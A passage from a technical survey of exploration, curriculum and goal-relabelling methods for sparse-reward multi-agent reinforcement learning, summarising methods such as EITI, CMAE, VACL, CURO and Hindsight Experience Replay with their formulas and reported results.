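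The main tests used the rover task from the previous section, in which several rovers must observe a point together. Each method trained the rovers with MAPPO, using ten seeds. In the hardest setting, the whole team of three to six rovers had to be at a single distant point at once. Rovers that maximised only the variety of their own observations failed, but those with the new bonus learned to earn high rewards.

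However, the experimenters multiplied the rover bonus by a point's value whenever a rover came close enough to observe that point. This gives rovers a reason to stay where the team has to gather. The paper doesn't state whether the comparison method had the same advantage. Three particle-world tasks provide cleaner evidence. The bonus had no such multiplier there and still beat the comparison method in all three. The paper doesn't compare the bonus with any other method for team exploration.

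### Rewarding influence on partners

An agent on the switch in Pass sees nothing new, but it changes what its partner can do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward this influence directly. In their first method, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), agent 1 receives

$$r + u_1 + \beta \log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)},$$

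where $r$ is the task reward, $u_1$ is a bonus for agent 1's own curiosity and $s_2'$ is agent 2's next state. The numerator takes agent 1's state and action into account, and the denominator doesn't. Learned models estimate both.

Suppose agent 2 steps through the doorway while agent 1 holds the switch. Given agent 1's position, the step succeeds with probability 1. If the door is open only 1% of the time, the probability without knowing agent 1's position is 0.01, so agent 1 receives a bonus of $\beta \ln 100 \approx 4.6\beta$. It receives no bonus when it has no effect on agent 2.

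But blocking a partner is also influence. If agent 1 stands in a corridor where agent 2 would normally get through 99% of the time, agent 2's failure to move earns agent 1 the same $4.6\beta$. The second method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), therefore takes into account how much the outcome is worth to agent 2:

$$\tilde r_2(s,\mathbf a) - \tilde r_2(s_2,a_2) + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2,a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s,\mathbf a)}\right) V_2(s')$$

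The first two terms measure agent 1's effect on agent 2's immediate reward. The last term is agent 1's effect on agent 2's next state, multiplied by the value of the resulting joint state. Rewards and values include agent 2's curiosity bonus, so opening a door to an unexplored room is valuable even before anyone has earned a task reward. As the bonus shrinks, only influence that leads to the task reward should remain valuable.

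*Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) makes a similar correction for agents that train without a central learner. Its method, MACE, measures how strongly an agent's action affects the novelty that a partner later collects. It gives more weight to large amounts of novelty, because otherwise an action that reliably led the partner to familiar states would count as much as one that led it to new states.

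Mutual Intrinsic Reward, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed for their mazes in 2025, needs no model of influence. It simply rewards an agent when a partner sees something new. In the version based on NovelD, agent $k$ receives

$$r^M_k = \max_{j \ne k}\, \max\big(\nu_{j,t} - \alpha\,\nu_{j,t-1},\; 0\big),$$

where $\nu_{j,t}$ is the RND error for agent $j$ at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. The method scales this reward by the agent's share of the team's own novelty and adds it to the agent's ordinary bonus. The scaling keeps agents from neglecting their own exploration, but it also reduces the reward for the agent waiting on a switch. And because the formula doesn't check who caused the new observation, an idle agent can profit from its partner's work.

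The addition raised NovelD's score on ten of 15 maps, lowered it on four and left one unchanged. With DEIR, a bonus that measures how far an observation is from earlier ones, it raised 14 scores and lowered one. The largest gains came on big maps for two agents, including a 16-by-16 map where NovelD's score rose from 0.44 to 1.25. For three agents, no method scored above 0.11 on any map of 12 by 12 or larger, so none overcame the exponential growth of the search. Each score is the best average reward a method reached, and Chen and colleagues don't state how many runs they made.

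These mazes suit the method because every map requires one agent to open the way for another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can hurt performance in hard tasks that don't need cooperation, and that it doesn't easily reward actions that affect a partner much later.

### Choosing what to count

Liu and colleagues' method, cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE), keeps joint counting manageable by counting only a few variables at a time. In their Push-Box task, where two agents must push a heavy box to a wall, CMAE can count only the box's positions instead of every arrangement of the agents and the box.

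CMAE starts with a separate count for each state variable, such as an agent's horizontal position or whether a door is open. Every few episodes, it picks a small group of variables $k$, favouring groups with a low normalised entropy

$$\eta_k = -\frac{\sum_s p_k(s)\log p_k(s)}{\log |S_k|},$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of visits with values $s$ and $|S_k|$ is the number of different values seen so far. A low score means that the team has seen some values much less often than others. CMAE then draws a batch of past states and makes the one with the rarest values a shared goal. Separate exploration policies receive a bonus for reaching it. Over time, the method adds groups with one more variable.

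The method needs no advice about which variables matter, but it needs the state as a short list of meaningful variables. It also ignores any variable that has never changed, so a door doesn't count as unexplored until the agents first open it by accident. This happens easily in Pass but would be very rare if several agents had to press switches together.

In 2021, CMAE solved Pass, Push-Box and Secret Room (an extension of Pass with four rooms) in all five runs within 3 million steps. Q-learning, Q-learning with a count bonus, EITI and EDTI all had a success rate of 0 after 3 million steps. Liu and colleagues then trained EITI and EDTI for up to 500 million steps. The table shows how many million steps each method needed. In the Island task, two agents must defeat a wolf that neither can beat alone.

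| Task and target success rate | CMAE | EITI | EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, 80% | 2.4 | 384 | 381 |
| Secret Room, 80% | 2.4 | 448 | 382 |
| Push-Box, 80% | 2.3 | 307 | 160 |
| Island, 20% | 7.5 | 480 | 322 |
| Island, 50% | 13.9 | over 500 | over 500 |

The paper's text reports more than 300 million steps for both rivals on the first three tasks, but its table lists 160 million for EDTI on Push-Box. For Island, the text reports "more than 3M" steps, while the table lists hundreds of millions.

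Better exploration explains only part of this gap. EITI and EDTI collected 16,384 steps before each update, so after 3 million steps they had updated their policies only about 180 times. CMAE used off-policy Q-learning, with a table of values on the first three tasks. Liu and colleagues tried collecting fewer steps between updates for EITI and EDTI on Secret Room, but this lowered their success rates.

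CMAE's lead was smaller in StarCraft combat when agents were rewarded only for winning. With three marines on each side, it won 48% of battles, compared with 12% for QMIX with a count bonus and none for plain QMIX. CMAE's win rate had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across runs. When it explored the full state instead of small groups of variables, it won only 9%.

Other methods narrow the search to variables the agents can affect. LAIES, which Boyin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, targets the lazy agents described in the previous section. The designer lists the external parts of the state, such as the position of the crate. LAIES estimates how much each agent's actions change those parts and rewards the agents for causing changes. A robot that stands idle or wanders in a corner affects nothing on the list and earns no bonus. However, the method relies on the designer to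 identify the crate as important, which the agents would otherwise have to discover themselves.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the hand-written list with a measurement. Their method, Influence Scope of Agents (ISA), first lets the agents act at random, for 2,000 steps in most tasks. It then estimates the mutual information between each action $a_i$ and the change in each state variable $s^k$, given the partners' actions:

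$$I(\Delta s^k;\, a_i \mid \mathbf a_{-i}) > \delta$$

A variable that passes this threshold for any of an agent's actions belongs to that agent's scope. In combat, each agent's scope contains its own position and the enemies' health. The exploration bonus counts the variables that all agents can influence separately from the agent's other variables:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s'_{\text{common}})}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s'_{\text{own}})}}$$

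An agent receives the first term only if its current action can influence a common variable. A soldier that walks around while its partners shoot therefore gets no credit for the damage they do. After the first success, ISA stores the final state and trains a second set of policies to reach it (see the section on goal-reaching).

Han and colleagues tested ISA with five seeds per task on three particle-world tasks and on StarCraft battles that gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. QMIX, COMA and IPPO failed to learn in this setting. In a battle of two units against one, ISA was 56% ahead of the next-best method after 1.6 million steps, counting the steps it spent on measurement. When the bonus counted the full state, the agents in this battle didn't learn at all.

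ISA requires less human guidance than LAIES, but still some. Han and colleagues chose $\delta = 0.3$ from a range in which the method identified the right variables for almost every action. Checking this requires knowing which variables are right. They also set $\beta$ to either 0 or 0.2 depending on the task. With $\beta = 0$, only the common variables count, and in combat these include the enemies' health, which decides the battle. ISA also can't detect an influence unless it shows up during random play. A shot lowers an enemy's health at once, but a crate that moves only when two robots pull together might never move in 2,000 random steps.

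Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TMAE*, look for variables that affect the reward, whether or not the agents can easily change them. TMAE, short for targeted multi-agent exploration, trains a model of the reward on past experience. It then sets one variable $S_i$ to each of its $N_i$ values in turn, leaves the rest of the state as it was, and measures how much the predicted distribution of rewards changes:

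$$w_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{s_i} D_{KL}\big(P(r \mid do(S_i = s_i)) \,\big\|\, P(r)\big)$$

Here $do(\cdot)$ means the method sets the value itself instead of selecting cases where it happened to occur, and $D_{KL}$ measures how different two distributions are. The bonus is the sum of the count bonuses for all variables, each weighted by $w_i$.

Suppose one state in 1,000 earns a reward, and the states that do are exactly those with the crate at the door. A variable that records only whether the crate is at the door gets a weight of about 3.5, and a variable that doesn't affect the reward gets 0. The weight still depends on how the designer divides up the state. If the designer records the crate's position as one of 100 squares, the weight falls to 0.07, because the formula averages over all the values.

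TMAE also can't calculate useful weights before the first nonzero reward. If every reward so far is 0, an accurate reward model predicts 0 whatever values the variables take, so all the weights are 0. The method has to rely on ordinary novelty until the team succeeds.

Sun and colleagues tested TMAE with five seeds in each of eight scenarios. It clearly outperformed its rivals in six and was about level with them in two. The three football scenarios gave a reward only for winning or losing. The five StarCraft scenarios also gave rewards when a unit died, so agents could start learning long before their first victory. In one StarCraft scenario, the learned weights were highest for the enemies' health, between 0.66 and 0.80, and much lower for vertical positions, at most 0.14 for enemies and 0.23 for allies. TMAE thus gave the most weight to roughly the same features a designer would have listed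 for LAIES.

### Shared plans and curiosity about values

MAVEN, which Mahajan and colleagues published in 2019, makes agents explore together without counting states. At the start of each episode, it draws a random variable $z$, which all agents receive and keep until the end. Training encourages different values of $z$ to produce different behaviour by increasing the mutual information

$$I(z;\tau) = H(z) - H(z \mid \tau),$$

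where $\tau$ is the team's trajectory and $H$ measures uncertainty. This quantity is largest when an observer could tell from the trajectory which $z$ the team had drawn.

In Pass, one value of $z$ could come to stand for the plan "agent 1 holds the switch while agent 2 goes through". Agents that explore at random rarely stick to such a plan. An agent that picks uniformly at random among five actions, one of which is waiting, stays on the switch for ten steps in a row only about once in 10 million tries. But the plans only have to differ from one another, and the differences may have nothing to do with the door. A later method, HMASD, extends the idea by giving both the team and each agent a range of skills. Among the methods compared with ISA in the StarCraft battles with rewards of +1 and −1, HMASD performed best.

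EMC, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces novelty of states with novelty of values. It uses value decomposition, and joint training makes each agent's value estimates $Q_i$ reflect what the partners do. A second network $\hat Q_i$ learns to predict them, and the whole team receives the average error as a bonus:

$$i_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \hat Q_i(\tau_i,\cdot) - Q_i(\tau_i,\cdot) \big\rVert_2$$

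Here $\tau_i$ is agent $i$'s own history. The amount to predict grows only linearly with the number of agents. EMC combines this bonus with an episodic memory like the one described earlier. The bonus is least informative before the first success, because all action values then approach zero and become easy to predict everywhere. A later section covers how EMC performs on tasks chosen by other researchers.

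### Where novelty is not enough

A team can succeed with the help of a bonus and still fail to learn from its successes. Sun and colleagues trained seven existing methods on a box-pushing task for 60,000 steps and counted the successful episodes. QMIX without a bonus had none. With RND, the team succeeded in 201 training episodes, but afterwards it succeeded in only 4.8% of its tests. EMC had 153 successes in training and a test success rate of 5.2%, while ICES had 233 and a rate of 3.2%. The training was short, but these three methods had already found the reward many times, so finding it was no longer the main obstacle.

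One possible reason is that the bonus still competes with the task reward. CMAE reduces this conflict by training one set of policies to explore and another on the task reward alone. When Liu and colleagues used a single set for both, CMAE's win rate in the three-marine battle fell from 48% to 25%. Separate policies require an off-policy method.

In other tasks, unfamiliar states don't lead to the reward. Liu and colleagues also tested a StarCraft battle in which three ranged units face five stronger close-range fighters. The only way to win is to scatter the enemies across the map and defeat them one by one. With the standard dense reward, every method won at least 75% of the battles. With a reward only for winning, CMAE, QMIX and Weighted QMIX never won, even when QMIX and Weighted QMIX were given a count bonus.

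## Curricula: starting where success is common

A curriculum changes the task itself, unlike intrinsic rewards, which only change what the agents look for. The agents first practise versions in which they succeed often, then move towards the target version.

Let $\phi$ describe one version of a task, such as the starting positions of the two robots and the crate. Let $p(\phi)$ be the distribution of versions in the real job, and $V(\phi,\pi)$ the success rate of joint policy $\pi$ on version $\phi$. The goal is to maximise the average of $V$ under $p$. If $V$ is close to zero on nearly all versions drawn from $p$, the team has almost no successes to learn from. A curriculum therefore trains the team on a different distribution $q(\phi)$, under which success is frequent, and moves $q$ towards $p$ as the team improves.

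If episodes start one step before the end, and the start moves back a step each time the agents learn the current one, they only ever have one new joint step to find. In the earlier toy game, with three agents and five actions each, this reduces the attempts needed to find three joint steps from about 2 million to about 375, the same reduction as returning to a recognised state.

Starting with a small team and adding agents can make a single joint step easier to find, which moving the start doesn't do. Suppose smaller teams also earn a reward when all their members are right, and agents join one at a time while the others keep their learned actions. Each new agent needs five attempts on average, so three agents need 15 attempts, compared with 125 if all three start together.

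A curriculum can also vary the reward or the strength of an opponent. In self-play, nobody has to plan the opponent's progress, because the opponent is learning too.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, worked out mathematically when a curriculum matters. Their single agent picks one number per episode and earns a reward for landing near a target. If the reward is dense, starting far from the target adds little training time. If only a narrow zone around the target gives a reward, training time grows roughly as $e^{d^2/2}/d^2$, where $d$ is the initial distance divided by the effective width of the zone. Raising $d$ from 4 to 6 makes training about 9,000 times longer. With the dense reward, the same change adds about 11% if the agent has to get within 0.1 of the target.

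The agent can also get stuck if actions take effort, because doing almost nothing becomes a second, inferior solution. Vastola and colleagues found that it helped to widen the zone at first, through heavy exploration, and narrow it later. But if they narrowed it too early, the agent settled on doing nothing. Their model has no partners, no value function and only one action per episode, so it can't predict how much a team would gain.

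### VACL: expanding from solved tasks

In 2021, a method called VACL combined a curriculum over starting positions and goals with one over the number of agents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, derived it from a lower bound on the team's average success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[V] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[V \log\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

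Training the policy on the current tasks raises the first term, and changing the tasks raises the second, which rewards spreading $q$ towards the full range of tasks. Because $V$ multiplies the logarithm, tasks that the team can't yet solve don't affect how the curriculum changes next.

In practice, VACL sorts tasks by success rate. Those above an upper threshold are solved, those between the two thresholds are active, and the rest are unsolved. Training repeats the following steps:

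1. The active set starts with easy tasks, for instance ones in which every landmark already has an agent nearby.
2. The team trains on a batch of active and solved tasks.
3. Active tasks whose success rate passes the upper threshold move to the solved set.
4. VACL takes each newly solved task and shifts its positions slightly, in a direction that leads away from other solved tasks, with some random noise added.
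5. It discards any result that the environment can't set up, such as an agent inside a wall, and adds the others to the active set.

VACL introduces larger teams gradually. When it moves from four agents to eight, a share $z$ of each batch still consists of four-agent tasks, and $z$ falls over time. The team size can then double again.

Chen and colleagues tested VACL with three seeds per experiment. In their version of Spread, agents earned a positive reward only when they had covered every landmark. With 100 agents and 100 landmarks, VACL reached 98% coverage. The best earlier figure was 89%, from a method that used dense rewards and let agents communicate. Coverage is the share of landmarks occupied, so 98% can still leave two empty.

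Lock-and-Return is a harder test of sparse rewards. Agents must find and lock all the boxes in an area and then return to where they started, with one reward for the locking and another for the return. With two agents and two boxes, VACL succeeded in 97.3% of attempts after 180 million steps, while the best of four competing methods averaged 5.0%. Training then continued to four agents and four boxes, where VACL succeeded in 97.0% of attempts after 230 million steps in total. Adding agents before boxes worked much better than the reverse.

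The best rival was reverse curriculum generation, a 2017 method that keeps the goal fixed and gradually moves the starting positions away from it. It did much better on a task where a single agent must use a ramp to get over a wall, but its 76.7% was still below VACL's 99.7%.

Several parts of VACL were essential. When Chen and colleagues generated new tasks from active tasks instead of newly solved ones, training failed because too many unsolvable tasks entered the active set. Testing the new tasks before adding them helped, but learning was still much slower. Switching abruptly from one team size to the next caused a sharp drop in performance. Removing the check for impossible tasks cut coverage from 97.2% to 0% in Hard-Spread, where agents have to pass through narrow gaps between obstacles, but made little difference in the open version with four agents.

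### When a smaller team is not an easier start

VACL, like earlier population curricula, is based on the assumption that more agents make a task harder. One of these earlier curricula, the evolutionary population curriculum (EPC), trains several teams in parallel, doubles their size at each stage and keeps the agents that adapt best.

In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022) tested this assumption on two games with opposite structures. In the first, ten players each choose one of ten actions and earn a reward only if all their choices differ. Random play succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts, compared with half the time when there are two players and two actions. MAPPO alone never learned the ten-player game. With a curriculum that steadily increased the number of players, it eventually did, though slowly and unreliably.

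In the second game, eight agents had to cover eight landmarks and earned nothing until they had covered at least four. The number of landmarks stayed fixed as the number of agents changed, so smaller teams were less likely to earn anything. Starting with few agents and adding more failed completely, as did training without a curriculum. Randomly chosen team sizes worked surprisingly well because they averaged about 11 agents, more than the eight in the full task. In VACL's experiments, the number of landmarks grew with the team, which explains why starting small worked there.

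Zhao and colleagues therefore let an algorithm choose the team size $c$. Their method, SPMARL, favours sizes where the critic's predictions are furthest from the returns:

$$LP(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V)^2\big]$$

Here $R$ is the return that followed a state and $V$ is the critic's prediction. A large error suggests that the team can still learn something at that size. Once average performance passes a threshold, the method moves towards the real team size. SPMARL solved both games and learned faster than a similar method that favoured sizes with high returns. However, its measure needs some reward, because if no team size ever earns one, the errors reflect only the critic's random starting values.

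Large teams can also hinder learning, even when they make success common. In a StarCraft battle with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Zhao and colleagues started with 15 agents and steadily reduced the number. The agents learned to win, unlike those trained with MAPPO alone, but they did worse than agents trained with an adaptive curriculum. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to harder credit assignment in larger teams.

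*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) trains teams to collect pellets without having many agents learn at once. Two agents learn together first. Others then join one at a time and learn from scratch, while the earlier agents' policies stay fixed. Each newcomer has predictable partners, as in the 15-attempt example above. But the earlier agents can't adapt to the newcomers, so the team may miss solutions that require several agents to change together.

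### Easing a penalty and then restoring it

A curriculum over the reward can help with relative overgeneralisation. In *CURO*, Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) first train a team without the penalty for failed coordination, then restore the penalty.

The earlier crate example, in which gripping together earns 1 and a lone grip costs the team $p$, shows why this can work. If a robot's partner grips with probability $x$, gripping is better on average when

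$$x > \frac{p}{1+2p}$$

With $p = 2$, gripping is the better choice only if the partner grips more than 40% of the time. A partner that chooses at random among five actions grips only 20% of the time, so the robots learn to stay away from the crate. With $p = 0$, gripping is better if the partner ever grips, so both robots can learn to do it. When the penalty returns, each robot has a partner that nearly always grips. The required probability never exceeds 50%, so the robots can keep gripping even if the penalty is huge.

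CURO carries over the learned values and, for off-policy methods, the replay buffer. The old successes in the buffer keep a few early penalties from erasing what the agents have learned. Some of the stored rewards are wrong for the new task because they include no penalty for lone attempts, but new experience gradually replaces them. Without the old buffer, teams did worse in both predator tasks described below.

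CURO tries intermediate penalties if going directly to the full penalty fails. With QMIX, one round of training without a penalty was enough in all of Shi and colleagues' tests, which used five seeds each. In one task, eight predators earned 10 for catching a prey together and lost 2 when one tried alone. QMIX and QPLEX failed, while Weighted QMIX and QMIX with CURO succeeded. In a larger version, 16 predators had to catch each prey in groups of at least three, and only CURO succeeded.

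The pattern was similar in four StarCraft battles where the team also lost points for damage to its own units. QMIX with CURO won nearly every battle on all four maps. Weighted QMIX learned to win on one map, and plain QMIX and QPLEX learned to win on none. CURO also improved most of the policy-gradient teams that Shi and colleagues tested on simulated robots. The learning curves include the steps CURO spent on the easier tasks, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

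CURO works by removing explicit penalties, so it doesn't apply to a task that gives only 0 or 1. It also doesn't make the search easier, since two robots acting at random still grip together only once in 25 attempts. And removing the penalties doesn't always correct the average rewards. If both −30s in the climbing game become 0, agent 1 still averages 4.3 for action b with a random partner, compared with 3.7 for action a, its part of the best joint action.

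### Self-play as an unplanned curriculum

When two teams learn by playing against each other, each faces an opponent of roughly its own strength. Both win often enough to learn, and each team's task gets harder as the other improves.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, showed how far this can go with a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders each earned +1 at every step when the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, while one to three seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes and ramps in the environment.

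The teams went through six stages. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and within another 10 million the hiders began to lock the ramps away. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

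With the standard settings, reaching the fourth stage, in which hiders lock the ramps, took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps) and 34 hours on OpenAI's distributed system. Training never converged with batches a quarter of the standard size or smaller. VACL's agent learned to use a ramp in 25 million steps, but in a much simpler setting with one moving seeker, one ramp, and tasks designed around that skill.

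Hide-and-seek gives a reward at every step after the preparation phase, so it isn't a sparse-reward game. But the experiment shows that competition can lead agents to behaviour that isn't explicitly rewarded. The skills they learned helped only a little on new tasks. Agents with hide-and-seek experience learned slightly faster and better than the comparison agents on three of five new tasks.

Rewards are rare in football. In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a system to control ten players in the full eleven-a-side game, over matches of 3,000 steps. They combined self-play with a planned curriculum of ten levels. On the first level, the players and the ball started close to the opponents' goal, and the opponents were slow and tired easily. When the team played well enough, it moved up a level and faced a copy of itself from the level below.

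After the tenth level, the team played against a growing pool of its earlier versions. In one phase, TiZero chose each opponent with a weight of $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the learning team's chance of beating it. An opponent the team beat half the time appeared 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. The choice of opponent matters because strength in football isn't a simple ranking, and a team that learns to beat its latest rival can forget how to beat an older one.

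Training took 45 days on 800 processor cores and two A100 graphics processors. TiZero then won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%, while the strongest earlier system won 54.3%. Training on the planned levels quickly made it almost as good as the game's built-in hard opponent, and self-play produced the rest of the improvement. However, the designers also rewarded passes and possession and penalised players for crowding together. The main experiments don't separate the effect of the levels from that of these extra rewards and penalties.

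Two robots with a crate have no opponent to make the task harder as it improves. A learned teacher can instead set goals of increasing difficulty, but AMIGo, the one tested in VACL's experiments, did poorly. Its agents succeeded in 40.8% of attempts on the ramp task and fewer than 2% on Lock-and-Return. VACL itself relies on solved tasks staying solved, which Chen and colleagues expect only when all agents cooperate. An opponent that improves can make a solved task difficult again.

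### Newer ways to choose the next task

*CCL* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2025), short for Collaborative Curriculum Learning, generates tasks by evolution. It pairs up existing tasks and creates new ones from the differences between them. Each agent's part of the task either changes or stays the same at random, so one agent's goal can move further away while another's stays put. To save computation, CCL estimates the quality of untested tasks from similar ones it has tried.

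CCL is meant to favour tasks that the team solves about half the time. The published fitness formula for a success rate $r$ is

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|r-0.5|}}$$

This value is lowest at a success rate of 50%, where it equals 0.5, and highest at 0% and 100%, where it is about 0.73. So either the method treats low values as good, or the formula contains an error.

The next table gives the success rates Lin and colleagues report, averaged over three seeds, for teams of two to four agents on tasks with a reward of 0 or 1.

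| Task | MAPPO alone | VACL | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-Use | under 1% | 94.7% | 98.4% |
| Lock-and-Return | under 1% | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| Spread | under 1% | 90% | 99% |
| Hard-Spread | under 1% | 91% | 95% |
| Push-Ball | 2% | 90% | 96% |

Using either curriculum instead of none makes a far larger difference than choosing between the two. VACL's own paper reports better results for it on two of these tasks, 99.7% on Ramp-Use and 97.2% on Hard-Spread, both above CCL's scores. The set-ups may differ, so CCL's lead over VACL is uncertain. CCL's clearest advantage is speed on Spread, where it needed 20 million steps and every other method needed more than 50 million.

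Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, keep the team fixed and change the strength of its scripted StarCraft opponents. Their method, CL-MARL, raises or lowers the game's difficulty level according to recent trends in wins and rewards. It won 40% of battles on the hardest maps, and on two maps it reached its best win rate 1.28 to 1.42 times as fast as the strongest competing method. But CL-MARL also changes how the team divides credit, and its average return of 17.85 is possible only with StarCraft's dense reward. These results are therefore weak evidence of what the curriculum alone would do for a team that receives no reward.

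Difficulty levels written for people can also be in the wrong order for learning agents. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) found that agents had more trouble with level 5 than with level 7 on some maps.

The VIP method gives a recorded battle to a video-understanding model, which recommends the next task. The video can reveal progress that the score doesn't show. In one case, a team had lost every battle, but the video showed it far outnumbering the last enemy before it panicked. The model recommended more training on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

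Pantè and colleagues trained teams on 16 tasks in a row, then gave them 10 million steps on each of three new battles. The table shows average win rates over five seeds. Stalkers fight at a distance and zealots at close range.

| Earlier training | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
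| Tasks chosen from text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Tasks chosen by learning scores (better of two methods) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| VIP | 53% | 84% | 76% |

VIP clearly helped in two battles, but curricula based on learning scores did worse than no curriculum. All the teams with earlier training had also trained for 160 million more steps than the team without it. With settings tuned for each battle, MAPPO without a curriculum beat VIP on two of the three maps, but finding those settings took about 17 billion steps per map.

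### Where easier tasks lead nowhere

Every planned curriculum needs a way to create intermediate tasks and start the agents in them. A simulator can place two robots beside a crate that is one square from the door, but in a real storeroom someone would have to carry the crate back after every attempt. Even in a simulator, the curriculum needs a check for impossible positions. VACL failed on Hard-Spread without one. Some tasks have no useful intermediate positions, such as a one-step task in which only one joint action earns a reward.

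What the team learns on one task must also carry over to the next. VACL assumes that a policy keeps its success rate when the positions change very slightly. This may not hold in a maze, where moving a landmark a short distance can put it on the other side of a wall and completely change the route to it. In StarCraft, even practice with the right kind of unit didn't guarantee better results. Marines appeared in about 70% of the random tasks and only once in each VIP curriculum, yet teams trained on the random tasks won 49% of the marine battles and teams trained on the VIP curricula won 53%.

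Finally, the real task may need a strategy that the easier one doesn't teach. If dozens of agents share eight landmarks, they can cover them by wandering about, so they don't need to learn which agent should go where. Pantè and colleagues also tested three stalkers against three zealots and against five, two battles that appeared in nearly all the curricula. After further training on each battle, agents whose tasks had been picked from text alone won 78% of the time against three zealots but never against five, the battle from the previous section that a team can win only by scattering the enemies. VIP's agents won that battle 34% of the time, with large differences between runs.

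A curriculum can work even when agents have to change their strategy. CURO's StarCraft teams fought more cautiously under the restored penalty and lost fewer units than QMIX teams trained without a penalty, yet they won nearly every battle. They already knew how to win and only had to learn to lose fewer units, whereas the stalkers had to replace a way of fighting that had worked before.

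## Goal-reaching: learning from failures before the first success

A curriculum needs a designer or an algorithm to prepare easier versions of the task, while goal-reaching methods take them from the team's own failures. If two robots drop the crate halfway to the door, their failed attempt is still a correct example of how to carry it halfway.

### Relabelling a failed attempt

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm for single agents. The policy and the value function take a goal $g$ as an extra input, so $Q(s,a,g)$ estimates how well action $a$ serves that goal. After each episode, the learner stores every step twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it reached, with the reward recomputed for that goal. This is called hindsight relabelling.

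Suppose one controller drives both robots. The crate starts at square 0 of a corridor, the door is at square 10, and the reward is 1 when the crate arrives at the goal square. A short failed attempt then gives two sets of rewards:

| Step | What the robots do | Crate | Reward for goal 10 | Reward for goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both pull | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | One lets go | stays at 1 | 0 | 0 |
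| 3 | Both pull | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 |

If all estimates start at zero, the attempt doesn't change the values for goal 10. For goal 2, the last step has a TD error of 1, so the controller learns that pulling together moves the crate from square 1 to square 2. The relabelled record is accurate because the actions would have moved the crate the same way whatever the goal. But a controller aiming for square 2 might have chosen other actions, so the method needs an off-policy learner.

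Practice on relabelled goals helps the robots reach the real goal only because a neural network can generalise from one goal to another. With a table of values, what they learn about goal 2 would not help them reach goal 10. As the robots get further, the relabelled goals move further away too, which Andrychowicz and colleagues describe as an implicit curriculum.

In the simplest test, an agent had to turn a row of bits into a target row by flipping one bit at a time. Deep Q-learning solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it, although a 50-bit row has about $10^{15}$ possible states. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the agents failed without relabelling and succeeded almost every time with it. Relabelling also helped when the goal never changed, though agents learned faster when they trained on several goals.

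*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the method: each goal has a binary reward, and a known function gives the goal that any state achieves. Using the crate's position as the goal satisfies both. The method also needs an outcome that can change before the task is complete. In the earlier game with 125 joint actions, if agents can observe only success or failure, a failed attempt can only be relabelled with failure as its goal, which doesn't show the agents how to succeed.

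Even with relabelling, the agent may never reach the real goal. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the goal may be too far away for random exploration to reach, in which case the agent learns only from failures.

### What is harder in a team

The crate's position is a goal for the whole team, but each robot sees only part of the storeroom. A central learner can work out during training which goal the team reached. After training, each robot has to pursue the goal, possibly without knowing where the crate is. In *LAGMA*, Na and Moon (2024) note that many team tasks don't state their goal, so agents discover it only through the reward. They also note that teams usually need a well-coordinated path, which may not be the shortest one.

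Relabelling is also harder to justify for independent learners, because their environment includes partners whose actions depend on the goal. If robot 2 was heading for the door, it might have acted differently had the team's goal been square 2.

Relabelling brings back the credit problem too. A third robot that was turning left in a corner also gets a relabelled example, in which it turned left before the crate reached square 2. It can learn that the turn was irrelevant only from many more examples.

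### Subgoals that depend on earlier rewards

MASER, which Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022) built on QMIX, gives each agent its own subgoal from the replay buffer. It looks through a stored episode and picks the observation at which the following score is highest:

$$\alpha \max_{a_i} Q_i(o_i,a_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{Q_{tot}}{N}$$

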